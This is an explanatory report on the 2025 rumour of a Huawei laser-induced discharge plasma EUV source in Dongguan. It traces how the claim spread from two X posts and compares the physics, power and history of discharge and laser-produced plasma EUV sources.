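# Huawei's reported laser-induced discharge plasma EUV source in Dongguan

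## What was reported in March 2025, and on what evidence

In March 2025 two users of the social platform X wrote that Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics group, was testing a Chinese-built extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine at its site in Dongguan, in southern China. They wrote that the machine used a laser-induced discharge plasma (LDP) source, in which an electric discharge heats tin vapour until it emits EUV light. They said trial production would follow in 2025 and mass production in 2026. If this was true, the Dutch company ASML could lose its position as the only commercial supplier of EUV lithography machines.

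Lithography is the step of chipmaking that prints the circuit pattern. The machine for it, a scanner, shines light onto a mask that carries the pattern of one layer of the chip, and its optics project a reduced image of the mask onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. A finished chip needs dozens of such layers. How fine a pattern one exposure can print depends on the wavelength of the light:

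smallest feature = k₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and k₁ is a process-quality factor that cannot fall below about 0.25 for dense lines. The best scanners for deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, the older method, use 193-nanometre light and have an NA of 1.35, so λ/NA is 143 nanometres. ASML's standard EUV scanner uses 13.5-nanometre light and has an NA of 0.33, so λ/NA is 41 nanometres. With equal k₁, the EUV scanner prints features about three and a half times finer in a single exposure.

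A chipmaker without EUV can still make small features by exposing one layer several times, but this takes more time and money and introduces alignment errors. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes "7 nm" chips for Huawei this way (the number is a trade label and no longer a measurement). TrendForce's *Decoding China’s Lithography Push to Challenge ASML* (2025) cites estimates that SMIC's wafers for the next generation, "5 nm", could cost up to 50% more than those of TSMC, the leading Taiwanese manufacturer, and that as few as a third of SMIC's chips could be usable. Access to EUV matters most for big, dense chips of these generations, such as the processors that train and run large AI models.

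Under US pressure, the Netherlands has kept ASML from selling EUV machines to Chinese customers since 2019. The date comes from a January 2025 South China Morning Post report, which Barnsley reposted in full on the chip-industry forum SemiWiki in *How China’s award-winning EUV breakthrough sidesteps US chip ban!* Clarke's *China-developed EUV lithography could trial in 2025* says the stated reason is that China could use the technology for AI and high-performance computing with military uses. ASML still sells DUV machines in China, which brought in 42% of its sales in the third quarter of 2025. No sale of an EUV scanner to China has been confirmed, but the US government has claimed that ASML may have shipped a banned machine there, which the company denies. A headline reporting this accompanies Sohail's *China’s In-House EUV Machines Reportedly Entering Trial Production In Q3 2025* on the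 hardware site Wccftech.

### How two posts became a news story

The two X accounts, @zephyr_z9 and @Ma_WuKong, posted the same photograph on 7 and 8 March 2025, according to the trade site All About Industries. One post, quoted by the site, claimed that the Chinese machine was "being tested at the Huawei facility in Dongguan", used LDP, and would enter test production in the third quarter of 2025 and mass production in 2026. Clarke, writing for the electronics news site eeNews Europe, linked to both posts and observed that neither gave a source.

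Little of that caution appeared in other coverage. On 8 March the hardware site TechPowerUp reported the claims as fact in *China Develops Domestic EUV Tool, ASML Monopoly in Trouble* (2025). It credited only "Yin Sun", without explaining who that is, and said, without evidence, that SMIC was already working with Huawei to fit the new scanners into its production. Two days later, TrendForce's *China’s Homegrown EUV Machines Rumored for Q3 Trial Production* (2025) named the two X accounts but took its technical content from TechPowerUp. Sohail took the images on X as a sign that a system was being tested in Dongguan. Li's *China's EUV breakthrough*, in the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes, was a step further from the original source, attributing the news to Wccftech and another website, XFastest.

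By the end of that week, the story was among the most-read at DigiTimes. Chen retold it in *Weekly news roundup*, using the word "reportedly" only in the headline. PhoneArena's *Huawei's EUV substitute could change the balance of power* stated that Huawei had produced the 13.5-nanometre light in these tests, a claim that was not in the posts as quoted. The wider coverage added no evidence beyond the two posts and a picture.

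Chen also reported that experts, including a TSMC researcher, thought the Chinese method could be more efficient than ASML's. Chen's source for this was probably another post on X. In the May issue of *The Chip Insider*, a newsletter of the analysis firm TechInsights, Hutcheson (2025) discussed a comment on X by "TSMC's Dr. Kim Seo-Yuen", who had called the development "a DeepSeek moment for lithography". (DeepSeek is the Chinese AI company whose cheap and capable model had startled investors that January.) Hutcheson asked whether the EUV story would go the same way, with a burst of coverage of China racing ahead and then that impression fading as people looked closer.

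Some of the trade press was sceptical from the start. The Dutch magazine Bits&Chips said the rumour came from "the backwaters of the internet", and van Gerven (2025), in *The irresistible whispers about China's semiconductor progress*, judged it highly unlikely to come true. Van Gerven reasoned that, as far as anyone outside knew, no Chinese firm had mastered even a "dry" 193-nanometre scanner, let alone the immersion type, which puts water between lens and wafer, and that both are much simpler than an EUV tool. Public knowledge cannot exclude a secret programme, but later news fits this argument. In September 2025, SMIC was still only testing a Chinese DUV scanner meant for the 28 nm generation, according to a Financial Times report that TrendForce summarizes.

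People made a similar mistake in autumn 2024. According to heise online's *Lithography systems*, word spread that China had built a DUV machine for 8 nm chips, but the Chinese government documents behind the claim described a machine for 65 nm processes with an overlay of 8 nm. People had mistaken the overlay, which is the accuracy with which a scanner places one layer on top of another, for the chip generation.

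### The timetable

Most outlets put trial production in the third quarter of 2025, but Clarke gives the second. All About Industries gives the second quarter in a subheading and the third in the X post quoted beneath it. That article relies on eeNews Europe elsewhere, so the earlier date may well be an error by Clarke that All About Industries copied, though the two X posts may have differed.

A larger ambiguity is what would be produced. Clarke understood the trial to mean that the machine would start printing chips. heise online described a plan to build the machines themselves, with a pre-series in summer 2025 and series production in 2026, and Sohail likewise wrote of mass production of EUV machinery. The quoted post could mean either. A trial run of chips needs only one working scanner, with masks and resist, whereas series production of scanners needs a supply chain for every mirror,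 stage and light source in them. Anyone checking the forecast later has to specify which reading they are testing.

The posts, as the press relayed them, also included none of the figures engineers use to judge a scanner. Nenni reposted the TechPowerUp article on SemiWiki in *China Develops Domestic EUV Tool, ASML Monopoly in Trouble*, and one commenter there objected that a claim to have a tool means nothing without its field size (the area it prints in one pass), numerical aperture, overlay and throughput. The commenter added that laboratories in the 1990s had EUV "tools" that produced 13.5-nanometre light, but that nobody made wafers with them.

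### The photograph

The picture was the only physical evidence, and it shows a different device from the reported EUV source. Clarke translates its Chinese label as "EUV lithography objective lens assembly and alignment interferometer", and the name of the maker, the Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics, appears below that.

An interferometer measures shapes with light. It splits a beam in two, sends one half to the surface under test and the other to a reference, then recombines them. Where the two paths differ by a fraction of a wavelength, the recombined light forms bright and dark fringes, which engineers can use to calculate how far the surface departs from its intended shape or position. The "objective lens" of an EUV scanner is a set of mirrors, because glass absorbs light of 13.5 nanometres. Those mirrors must be accurate to well under a nanometre, so anyone who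 wants to build them needs an instrument of this kind.

It follows that the photograph does not show a scanner. It does not show a light source either, and an interferometer for checking mirrors can work with an ordinary visible laser, so the existence of one does not even imply that a working EUV source stood nearby. The size is wrong as well: heise online estimated the box at about half the size of ASML's EUV systems. (The newest of those, by the figures in Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?*, is 14 metres long, weighs 150 tonnes and costs $350 million.)

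The label names the maker but not Huawei or Dongguan. Changchun is in north-east China, some 2,500 kilometres from Dongguan. The institute could have delivered the instrument to a customer in the south, but nothing legible in the picture supports that. The image had also circulated before. Both heise online and a commenter on SemiWiki traced it to TikTok, and the commenter suspected that someone had added the name Huawei to attract attention.

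Several publications misread the picture in smaller ways. All About Industries presented the device as the interferometer in a Huawei EUV system. Heise online had a correct translation of the label but guessed that the device aligned silicon wafers. Readers did better, and one pointed out under the TechPowerUp article that this was equipment for making a component, and that showing it as an EUV machine was like claiming to build cars because you have a machine for making brake handles.

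Schmoe, tokenanalyst and other members of the Sino Defence Forum discussed the picture at about the same time in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*. The forum's members follow Chinese industry closely and mostly with sympathy. One replied that the picture had already appeared there and showed an instrument for calibrating EUV optics, but still thought it a good sign that China was close to a finished product. Another counted at least three such instruments in the image and wondered about preparations for mass production. These members read a lot into one undated photograph. It supports the more modest conclusion that the Changchun institute, which had earlier built a two-mirror EUV objective, was equipping itself or others to assemble EUV optics.

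### The Harbin light source

One part of the story is documented, but it concerns work in Harbin rather than Dongguan. On 30 December 2024, a Harbin Institute of Technology team under Professor Zhao Yongpeng won first prize in a regional competition for putting university and institute research into practice. Its entry was a "discharge plasma extreme ultraviolet lithography light source". According to the South China Morning Post report that Barnsley reposted, the institute said on its website that the source had "high energy conversion efficiency, low cost, compact size and relatively low technical difficulty", and that it produced light centred on 13.5 nanometres, which met an "urgent demand" in lithography.

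The quoted passages come from an institute describing its own prize-winner, and they contain no figure for power or running time. The newspaper added that the timing of the discharge pulses remained a significant technical challenge and that some had doubts about how much power the method could deliver. Zhao declined an interview. The newspaper's article does not mention Huawei.

Zhao's work on discharge sources, which began in 2008, is well documented. *13.5 nm Extreme Ultraviolet Light Source Based on Discharge Produced Xe Plasma* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2018) described a prototype that fired a thousand times a second and included a power supply, a debris trap and optics to collect the light. That device used xenon gas, while the newspaper described a later method in which a laser first vaporizes tin between two electrodes. More recently, Asia Times, citing Chinese media, named Zhao's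 group as one of two Chinese teams working in parallel on EUV light sources.

The connection between this project and Dongguan rests on repetition in news reports. On 10 March, TrendForce presented the two together as a sign that China had found another way to make EUV light, and attributed the light source to "a research team from Harbin Provincial Innovation". No such body appears in the original report. The phrase is the first half of the competition's name, the Harbin Provincial Innovation Achievement Transformation Competition. Sohail's article has the same truncated name. In November 2025 TrendForce, now citing Wccftech, wrote that the tool in Dongguan was "believed to be developed by China's Harbin Provincial Innovation". A copying error was now reported as the name of the developer of Huawei's machine, and two outlets that had printed the same mistake looked like separate sources.

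The technical description seems to have spread the same way. TechPowerUp praised the Dongguan system for its simpler architecture, smaller footprint, better energy efficiency and potentially lower cost, the same four merits the Harbin institute had claimed for Zhao's source. Its sentences on tin between electrodes, colliding electrons and ions, and the high-energy lasers and complex control chips of ASML's method also closely resemble those in the January newspaper report. None of this is independent information about a machine at Huawei. Most likely someone took a description of the Harbin source and attached it to the rumour.

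Rumours of such a link had circulated before the posts. In early March, a member of the Sino Defence Forum wrote of months of "hubbub" about Huawei working on LDP from Harbin, and asked how credible it was. When broadsword posted the Harbin report in *Chinese semiconductor thread II* in January, a moderator replied that China's light source would instead come from institutes in Shanghai or Changchun, citing patent filings and an official visit. Another member described the Changchun source as a laser-produced plasma (LPP), the type that ASML uses. These are anonymous opinions, but if they are right, the institute named on the photographed machine was pursuing LPP rather than the LDP described in the posts.

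An LDP source may also be used for something other than a scanner. The Chinese paper *Laser-Induced Discharge Plasma Extreme Ultraviolet Source* (2024) calls the method promising for mask inspection, microscopic imaging and spectral measurement, and one forum member thought its real purpose was inspecting masks for defects. Even firm proof of an LDP source in Dongguan would therefore not show whether it was there to print chips.

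Huawei is clearly interested in EUV lithography. TechSpot reported that the company had earlier patented a component that evens out the interference patterns EUV light otherwise produces on the wafer. A patent does not require a working machine, though, and this one covers how the light is handled rather than how it is generated. Reuters later reported, citing its own unnamed sources, that a prototype EUV machine was finished in early 2025. Clarke, TechPowerUp, TrendForce and Sohail do not quote anyone at Huawei about the Dongguan test, and the company is not known to have publicly confirmed or denied it in 2025.

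## How the two kinds of source make EUV light

Companies have sold light sources that use LDP, the method named in the posts about the reported Dongguan source. LDP and ASML's LPP both make EUV light by heating tin until it becomes a plasma, a gas whose atoms have lost some of their electrons. An electric current does most of the heating in LDP, while a powerful laser does all of it in LPP. This difference affects almost every other part of the source.

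### Why both methods use hot tin

A photon of 13.5-nanometre light carries 92 electronvolts (eV) of energy, far more than the outer electrons of a neutral tin atom release when they drop between energy levels. Highly charged tin ions can release that much. The useful light comes from tin atoms that have lost between 6 and 13 of their 50 electrons, according to *Influence of CO2-laser pulse parameters on 13.5 nm extreme ultraviolet emission features* (Zakharov, Wang and colleagues, 2021). Each of these ions has a great many transitions near 13.5 nanometres, which together form one bright band. A scanner's mirrors reflect only light in a 2% range around that wavelength, which engineers call in-band light.

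Conversion efficiency is the share of the energy put into the plasma that comes out as in-band light. In *Discharge-produced plasma extreme ultraviolet (EUV) source and ultra high vacuum chamber*, Dolgov, Yakushev and colleagues (2014) give an efficiency for laboratory discharge sources of up to 2% with tin but only 0.5–0.7% with xenon, the gas used in Zhao's 2018 prototype.

Makers of EUV sources usually give the plasma's temperature as about 200,000 °C. Zakharov and colleagues put the best range at 30–50 eV, or 350,000 to 580,000 degrees (1 eV corresponds to 11,600 degrees). A plasma's core is hotter than its edge, so a general figure can't be more exact than "a few hundred thousand degrees".

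Density matters too, because tin plasma absorbs the same light it emits. In *Enhanced Extreme Ultraviolet Emission from Laser-heated Blow-Off Tin Plasmas*, Polek, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) saw a dip near 13.5 nanometres in the spectrum of plasmas from solid tin, where cooler outer layers had absorbed light from the core. A good source therefore needs a plasma that is hot, fairly dense and small. In *Laser-Induced Discharge Plasma Extreme Ultraviolet Source*, Wang, Xuan and colleagues in Guangzhou and Wuhan (2024) report a calculated optimum for discharge sources of about 30 eV and 10¹⁸ electrons per cubic centimetre.

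### LDP step by step

Early discharge sources had no laser and soon reached limits of power and lifetime (Schriever, Semprez and colleagues, 2012, *Laser-produced plasma versus laser-assisted discharge plasma*). The German company XTREME technologies developed LDP as the successor with the Japanese firm Ushio. XTREME described the process in *Making extreme-UV light sources a reality*, an article for the optics society SPIE.

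In a laser-induced discharge plasma source, two discs stand close together in a vacuum chamber. Each turns with its lower edge in a bath of liquid tin, which coats it with a thin film. The discs are the electrodes, and the tin connects them to a bank of charged capacitors. The vacuum between the discs keeps current from flowing until a laser pulse vaporizes a little of the tin on one disc. The vapour fills the gap, the capacitors discharge through it, and the current turns it into a hot plasma.

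The current also compresses the plasma. Any current produces a magnetic field around itself, and this field pushes the moving charges inward, an effect known as a pinch. For a current I in a column of radius r, the inward pressure at the surface is

p = μ₀I² / (8π²r²)

where μ₀ is the magnetic constant. With 4,500 amperes and a radius of 0.1 millimetres, this comes to about 320 atmospheres. Electrons at the optimum temperature and density push outward with only about 50, so a current of a few thousand amperes can squeeze the plasma to a fraction of a millimetre. In Wuhan, Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Micro-pinch formation and extreme ultraviolet emission of laser-induced discharge plasma*, used a high-speed camera to record such a pinch forming while the current was still rising.

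The laser in this scheme mainly triggers the discharge, which supplies most of the energy. In the small source that Dolgov and colleagues built, each laser pulse carried at most 37 millijoules, while the discharge carried 1.85 joules, at least fifty times as much. The flash of EUV light lasted about 100 nanoseconds. After each pulse, the discs bring up fresh tin for the next one. Ushio's commercial source repeats the cycle up to 10,000 times a second, as Teramoto, Morimoto and colleagues (2024) report in *LDP EUV source performance and cost-of-ownership improvement*.

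The light leaves through a debris filter, usually a "foil trap" of thin metal blades set edge-on to the light. Light passes between the blades, while much of the flying tin sticks to them. Behind the trap, a mirror system called the collector gathers the light and directs it to the intermediate focus, the point where it enters the scanner from the source.

### LPP step by step

ASML's method starts with a jet of molten tin. *Light sources for high-volume manufacturing EUV lithography*, by Fomenkov, Brandt and colleagues, describes the company's sources as of 2017. In these, the jet breaks up into tiny drops, which merge in flight into larger ones about 30 micrometres across. About 50,000 of the larger drops cross the vacuum chamber every second, travelling at 60 to 120 metres per second.

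Two laser pulses hit each tin droplet. The droplet is much smaller than the focus of the main laser, so a weaker pre-pulse first spreads it into a wider, thinner target. The main pulse, from a carbon dioxide laser, then turns the tin into plasma. On one of ASML's development systems, the pre-pulse raised the conversion efficiency from about 1% to about 2.5%, and later improvements to the laser and the target took it past 5%.

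A carbon dioxide laser suits an EUV source because it heats a less dense plasma, which reabsorbs less of its own EUV light. Laser light heats a plasma mainly where the density of free electrons reaches a critical value, which is inversely proportional to the square of the laser's wavelength. That value is 10¹⁹ electrons per cubic centimetre for a carbon dioxide laser at 10.6 micrometres, and a hundred times higher for a common solid-state laser at 1.06 micrometres.

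The collector is a curved mirror shaped like part of an ellipsoid, with a hole in the middle for the laser beam. The plasma forms at one focus of the ellipsoid, and the mirror sends the light to the other, which is the intermediate focus. Hydrogen flows through the chamber to protect the mirror. It slows down fast tin ions, carries away heat, and reacts with tin that has settled on the mirror:

Sn + 4H → SnH₄

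Pumps can remove the resulting gas, but some of it breaks down first and leaves tin on the mirror again. ASML still uses this basic design. In February 2026 it demonstrated a source running at 100,000 droplets a second, up from the present 60,000, according to van Gerven (2026), *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept*.

### Timing, heat and debris

Timing is harder in LPP, because the laser and droplet must meet to within about two micrometres, and a droplet moving at 75 metres per second covers that distance in 27 nanoseconds. In LDP the tin is always on the surface of the disc, so the laser cannot miss it. *High-brightness LDP source for actinic patterned mask inspection* (Teramoto, Sayan and colleagues, 2020) reports that its source needs no such synchronization. But an LDP source must recharge its capacitors and deliver an equal discharge thousands of times a second, which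 may be the pulse-timing difficulty that the South China Morning Post mentioned for the Harbin source.

XTREME, which was selling the rival LDP source, emphasized this difference in its SPIE article. It called LPP "inherently unstable" and said LPP faced problems of physics, whereas LDP faced only problems of engineering. But by 2017 ASML's LPP sources held the light dose to within 0.5%, and chipmakers now use LPP in mass production.

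Heat is the greater difficulty for LDP. An LDP plasma forms a few millimetres or less from its electrodes, whereas an LPP plasma forms away from solid parts. Ushio's source puts up to 15 kilowatts into the discharge, and much of that ends up in the discs. Rotating the discs spreads the heat, and the liquid tin carries it to an external cooler. The tin film also takes much of the wear that would otherwise erode the discs. Wang, Wang and Zuo (2020), in *Characteristics of laser induced discharge tin plasma and its extreme ultraviolet radiation*, credit tin-coated rotating discs with much of the method's progress. But every increase in power puts more heat into the same discs. Hong (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes a discharge source without electrodes that drives the current by induction. This avoids electrode wear, but the source is meant for medium power.

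Both methods spray tin towards expensive mirrors, and both lose some EUV light in stopping it. ASML uses hydrogen, which absorbs up to 20–30% of the light. An LDP source uses a foil trap, whose blades block some of the light. The trap that Dolgov and colleagues used had 150 molybdenum blades, rotated 100 times a second and caught any debris slower than 500 metres per second. Magnets in front of the trap deflected charged particles, and only ions with more than 150,000 eV of energy could reach the mirrors.

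Such filters work well enough for commercial use. XTREME's *Progress on Laser Assisted Discharge Produced Plasma (LDP) EUV Light Source Technology* (2012) reported a collector life of about 1,500 production hours. ASML's 2017 figure of more than 100 billion pulses equals about 560 hours of continuous firing at 50,000 pulses a second. These figures suggest that debris alone did not rule LDP out. They do not show that LDP is cleaner, because ASML's source was more powerful and a factory collector does not receive pulses all the time. Ushio has since redesigned its filter, and Teramoto and colleagues expect the change to double the collector's life.

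### Do the electrodes block the light?

In an LDP source, light leaves the plasma in all directions, and much of it hits the disc electrodes. ASML's collector could not fit around the plasma because the discs and the tin baths occupy that space.

LDP designs address this with a different collector. It stands off to one side, behind the foil trap, and consists of nested mirrors that the light strikes at a shallow angle. Even a plain metal surface reflects EUV light well at such angles. Dolgov and colleagues measured or assumed 83% reflectivity for their molybdenum-coated mirrors, compared with less than 70% for the multilayer mirrors that reflect light arriving head-on. LPP collectors also miss some of the light, as the largest cover 5.5 steradians, or 44% of the sphere around the plasma. XTREME's diagrams show LDP light going out into a half-sphere, so in principle a similar share is available.

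An LDP collector loses light in several ways. Its nested mirrors miss light outside their range of angles, their edges cast shadows, and the foil trap blocks some of the light before it reaches them. The source of Dolgov and colleagues is an extreme case. Each pulse sent about 28 mJ of in-band light into the half-sphere, but by their figures only about 0.14 mJ, or half a percent, reached the sample position. Their instrument was built for testing materials and had an opening only 10 millimetres wide, so a production collector should do far better. Still, the loss shows why the amount of light made in the plasma is a poor guide to the amount a scanner receives.

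The size of the plasma also limits how much of its light a scanner can use. The scanner's optics accept light only up to a certain product of plasma area and collection angle, which Fomenkov and colleagues put at 1 to 3.3 mm²·sr. The plasma in Ushio's source measures about 0.2 by 0.45 millimetres, which is larger than an LPP plasma. Even if a collector gathered light over a full hemisphere, the product would be about 0.6 mm²·sr, so a well-pinched LDP plasma is small enough, though a poorly pinched one may not be.

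### Is LDP simpler, smaller and cheaper?

The advantages that the Harbin institute claimed for its source have some basis. An LDP source needs no droplet generator and no carbon dioxide laser of more than 20 kilowatts, which Polek and colleagues call complex and expensive.

A working LDP source is nevertheless more complicated than the principle behind it. It replaces the big laser and the droplets with rotating electrodes in a vacuum, circulating liquid metal, high-current electronics and a debris filter. Wang, Xuan and colleagues praise the simple structure, but add that an LDP source is difficult to design because many parameters interact, such as electrode shape, gap and how fast the current rises. XTREME also had difficulty in practice, and admitted that the availability of its first source at the Belgian research centre imec was at first "very disappointing". After a major redesign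 in 2012, the source ran more than 90% of the time in its best weeks and averaged just over 75% over 13 weeks.

The claim that LDP is smaller is plausible for the source itself. ASML's drive laser usually sits on the floor below the scanner, and mirrors guide its beam up. LDP needs neither that laser nor those mirrors, but it doesn't shrink the rest of the scanner.

The evidence on cost is either old or from a competitor. A Semiconductor Digest report from before 2009, when scanners needed far less light, cites the industry consortium SEMATECH as saying that discharge sources cost less and used less energy than laser ones. XTREME argued that the cost of LPP rises with every laser amplifier added, which is reasonable but is a competitor's view. Neither gives a price for an LDP source strong enough for today's scanners. Chipmakers care about the cost per wafer, and a cheap source that is too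 weak slows down a very expensive scanner.

### The Guangzhou and Wuhan experiment

In Chinese work on LDP published in 2024, Wang, Xuan and colleagues fired a carbon dioxide laser once a second at a slowly consumed disc of solid tin, which served as the negative electrode. The positive electrode, a steel hemisphere, stood 8 millimetres away. They recorded the EUV spectrum with the laser alone, then with 7 and 15 kilovolts (kV) across the gap.

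The team measured the voltage, the current and the shape of the spectrum. At 7 kV the in-band light was hardly stronger than with the laser alone, while at 15 kV it was clearly stronger. The peak of the spectrum moved the wrong way, from 13.7 to 14.0 nanometres. All the energies and efficiencies in the paper come from a computer simulation of the experiment:

| Simulated quantity | Laser alone | Discharge at 7 kV | Discharge at 15 kV |
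|---|---|---|---|
| Energy put in | 0.145 J | 6.48 J | 28.1 J |
| In-band light | 3.21 mJ | 3.5 mJ | 65.0 mJ |
| Conversion efficiency | 2.21% | 0.054% | 0.23% |
| In-band share of all light emitted | 9.21% | 0.42% | 1.69% |
| Highest in-band output per cm³ of plasma | 20,000 MW | 0.09 MW | 0.3 MW |

The paper emphasizes the increase from 3.5 to 65 mJ as proof that supplying more electricity can quickly raise the output of an LDP source. From 7 to 15 kV, the light did grow much faster than the energy supplied. But the laser alone was almost ten times as efficient as the 15 kV discharge, and the 7 kV discharge used more than six joules of electricity to make about as much in-band light as the laser had made with a fortieth of the energy.

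The likely reason is a slow circuit. In a circuit with capacitance C and inductance L, the current takes about (π/2)√(LC) to peak. Here that is 1.3 microseconds, more than ten times as long as the whole EUV flash in Dolgov and colleagues' source. During that time the plasma spreads out, and its cooler outer parts absorb light from the core. The researchers therefore want to lower the inductance to make the current rise faster. In their companion simulation, *激光诱导放电等离子体极紫外辐射的模拟*, they also found that the speed of the rise matters greatly.

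Wang, Wang and Zuo had earlier estimated a conversion efficiency of the same order of magnitude, 0.15% at 15 kV, from the light they recorded with a similar set-up and a 6-millimetre gap. Dolgov and colleagues had already reported 1.5% with a shorter gap, so neither result is the limit of the method.

Two members of the Wuhan group, Wang Xinbing and Zuo Duluo, gave a robotics institute in Dongguan as a second address in the 2021 paper with Zakharov. So people who knew EUV sources had slight ties to the city before the rumour, but this does not connect them with Huawei. The 2024 paper lists Guangzhou's research programme and the Chinese Academy of Sciences as its funders.

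Wang, Xuan and colleagues propose their source for inspection and measurement rather than for printing chips. In chip printing, they write, LPP has gradually replaced LDP. Ushio's sources are already used in mask-inspection tools. These tools examine a small area at a time, so they need a bright plasma, one that emits a lot of light from a small spot. A scanner has to expose more than a hundred wafers an hour through a long series of mirrors that absorb most of the light, so it needs high total power.

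## How much power the discharge method has delivered

XTREME, the company that took LDP furthest towards chip printing, measured 74 watts from its best source in October 2012, and only in bursts. ASML's strongest production machines now run at 600 watts. Both figures are for EUV power at the intermediate focus.

### Why watts decide wafers per hour

The light-sensitive coating on a wafer needs a certain amount of EUV energy per square centimetre, called the dose. The time a scanner spends on one wafer is therefore roughly

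t = D × A / (T × P) + t₀

where D is the dose, A the exposed area, P the power at the intermediate focus, T the share of that light that survives the scanner's mirrors, and t₀ the time for loading, aligning and moving the wafer. T is very small. Mizoguchi (2025), in *Today and Future of High Power EUV Source*, calculates that 11 mirrors, each reflecting 68% of the light, pass only 1.4% of it, and that 100 wafers an hour take a source of at least 250 watts.

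ASML's numbers fit the formula. ASML (2012) published the first three pairs below when it announced its purchase of Cymer, the American maker of its LPP sources. The 250-watt pair comes from ASML's *Our business strategy*, and TechSpot reported the last two.

| Power at intermediate focus | Wafers per hour | Power × time per wafer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 W | 7 | 5.7 kJ | At customers, 2012 |
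| 30 W | 18 | 6.0 kJ | Forecast from a laboratory test, 2012 |
| 105 W | 69 | 5.5 kJ | Target for 2014 |
| 250 W | 125 | 7.2 kJ | Reached in 2018 |
| 600 W | about 220 | 9.8 kJ | Recent production models |
| 1,000 W | over 330 | up to 10.9 kJ | Planned before 2030 |

Up to about 100 watts, doubling the power nearly doubles wafer output. Above that, each extra watt adds less because t₀ makes up more of the total time per wafer. ASML may also assume a higher dose for its newer machines, which would also reduce the gain per watt shown in the table.

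The light must also be steady, because an uneven dose changes the width of the printed lines. LDP produced too little light, but its output was steady. XTREME reported dose variation below 0.1% (three standard deviations) with 9 kilowatts going into the source, when ASML's limit was 0.2%.

### How much electricity an LDP source would need

Engineers at XTREME and the Fraunhofer Institute for Laser Technology in Aachen set out the power of an LDP source as a product of five factors. The formula comes from a 2012 poster by Küpper, Vieker and colleagues, *Power Scaling of the Xtreme LDP EUV Source*:

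P = f × E × CE × η × T_opt

Here f is the number of discharges per second and E is the energy stored in the capacitors for each discharge, so f × E is the electrical input power. CE is the conversion efficiency, η is the share of the light that can be collected, and T_opt is the transmission of the optics between the plasma and the intermediate focus. The poster combines CE and η into a "collectable" efficiency, with best values of 2.1% at 3 joules per pulse and 1.6% at 10 joules.

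Küpper and colleagues give no value for T_opt, so a worked example has to assume one. Zhao and colleagues, the Harbin group, used 10% when they converted the output of an older XTREME source from 35 watts in the half-sphere to 3.5 watts at the intermediate focus. XTREME also plotted its collectable light per half-sphere, so 10% seems a fair assumption here. The table also includes 30%, which is generous, and 100%, which is impossible but gives a lower limit on the input.

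| Power wanted | Input at 100% transmission | Input at 30% | Input at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 W | 16 kW | 52 kW | 156 kW |
| 600 W | 38 kW | 125 kW | 375 kW |
| 1,000 W | 63 kW | 208 kW | 625 kW |

For example, 250 watts requires an input of 250 / (0.016 × 0.10), or about 156,000 watts. At 10 joules per pulse, that is about 15,600 discharges a second.

By the same arithmetic, the 15-kilowatt source that Teramoto and colleagues described in 2024 would deliver about 24 watts to a scanner. Even with perfect optics, it would fall just short of 250 watts. XTREME already had configurations for 20 and 50 kilowatts in 2012, so 15 kilowatts is not the method's limit. With 10% transmission, the 50-kilowatt configuration would deliver 80 watts.

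### The LDP machine at imec

According to Mizoguchi, ASML's first full-field EUV scanner, the Alpha Demo Tool of 2006, had a discharge source designed for about 10 watts. ASML delivered Alpha Demo Tools to imec in Belgium and to a SEMATECH laboratory in Albany, New York.

According to van Gerven's *Ushio sells its first EUV light source*, XTREME began as a joint venture of two German laser companies, Lambda Physik and Jenoptik. Ushio took full ownership in 2008 and bought Philips's EUV business in 2010. ASML was then building six pre-production NXE:3100 scanners. Five received LPP sources from Cymer, and the sixth, for imec, received an LDP source from XTREME.

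Installation at imec started in March 2011, and the scanner had printed its first wafers by July. Electronics Online's *New scanner produces wafers* (2011) reported that the machine exposed wafers 20 times faster than an earlier device, and that the source should reach 100 watts and 60 wafers an hour by early 2012. Zhao and colleagues put the source's initial power at only 4–5 watts.

XTREME's laboratory source produced much more power than the machine in the field. Ushio (2011) announced 30 watts of continuous output that October, up from 15 in February, and said it had solved problems with debris and heat. The 30 watts were measured behind the opening at the intermediate focus. Ushio also mentioned a prototype with output "equivalent to 100 W", wording that suggests the figure was calculated from the light at the plasma rather than measured.

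A year later, a complete source produced the 74 watts, measured in the same place. In burst mode, a source fires for a short time and then pauses, so its parts can cool. By then the imec source's poor early availability had improved and it had been used to print 3,000 wafers, while all six NXE:3100 machines together had printed more than 23,000. XTREME had also supplied ASML with two sources to develop the next scanner, the NXE:3300B. But the planned power upgrade at imec was still listed as "soon".

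XTREME ended its October 2012 presentation by saying that LDP was scalable in the long term. According to Mizoguchi, Ushio turned the technology to mask inspection in about 2013, and the Japanese company Lasertec adopted it for its inspection machines in about 2016. Teramoto and colleagues report that these sources now run for five weeks between maintenance stops. When Ushio's first such source passed its acceptance test, van Gerven wrote that after 15 years of work the company might earn a place in EUV after all, though in making masks rather than chips.

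### Why LPP won

In 2012, LPP had no clear lead over the discharge method in published power figures, so those figures do not explain ASML's choice. Cymer's sources gave customers up to 11 watts, and ASML and Cymer had just shown a sustained 30 watts in the laboratory. XTREME had reported 30 watts a year earlier, though Cymer and XTREME may have tested under different conditions.

ASML says it chose LPP because it promised less downtime for maintenance and could scale to higher power. ASML gave this explanation long after LPP had prevailed, but LDP's problem with hot electrodes supports it. An LPP source produces most of its waste heat in the drive laser, well away from the plasma.

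Money also mattered. Mizoguchi describes Cymer as struggling with the cost of EUV development when ASML bought it, and *ASML customers 'intensify' EUV development* (2013) mentions a period of under-investment. ASML valued the deal at €1.95 billion and promised it would speed up EUV development. By July 2013 ASML reported sources good enough for 40 wafers an hour. Mizoguchi dates stable week-long runs at 40–80 watts at TSMC and Intel to 2015. LDP had no comparable effort behind it after 2012, so nobody knows how much power it would have delivered with the same funding.

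During the merger review for its purchase of Cymer, ASML repeated that customers could choose their light source and that its scanners would work with all of them. Gigaphoton's experience suggests that this promise did little to help other suppliers sell their sources. The Japanese company developed an LPP source that, like ASML's, uses a carbon dioxide laser and tin droplets. It reached 330 watts, more than four times XTREME's best, but found no buyer. Mizoguchi blames both ASML's ownership of Cymer and the withdrawal of Japan's scanner makers from EUV. Gigaphoton closed its development site in 2022.

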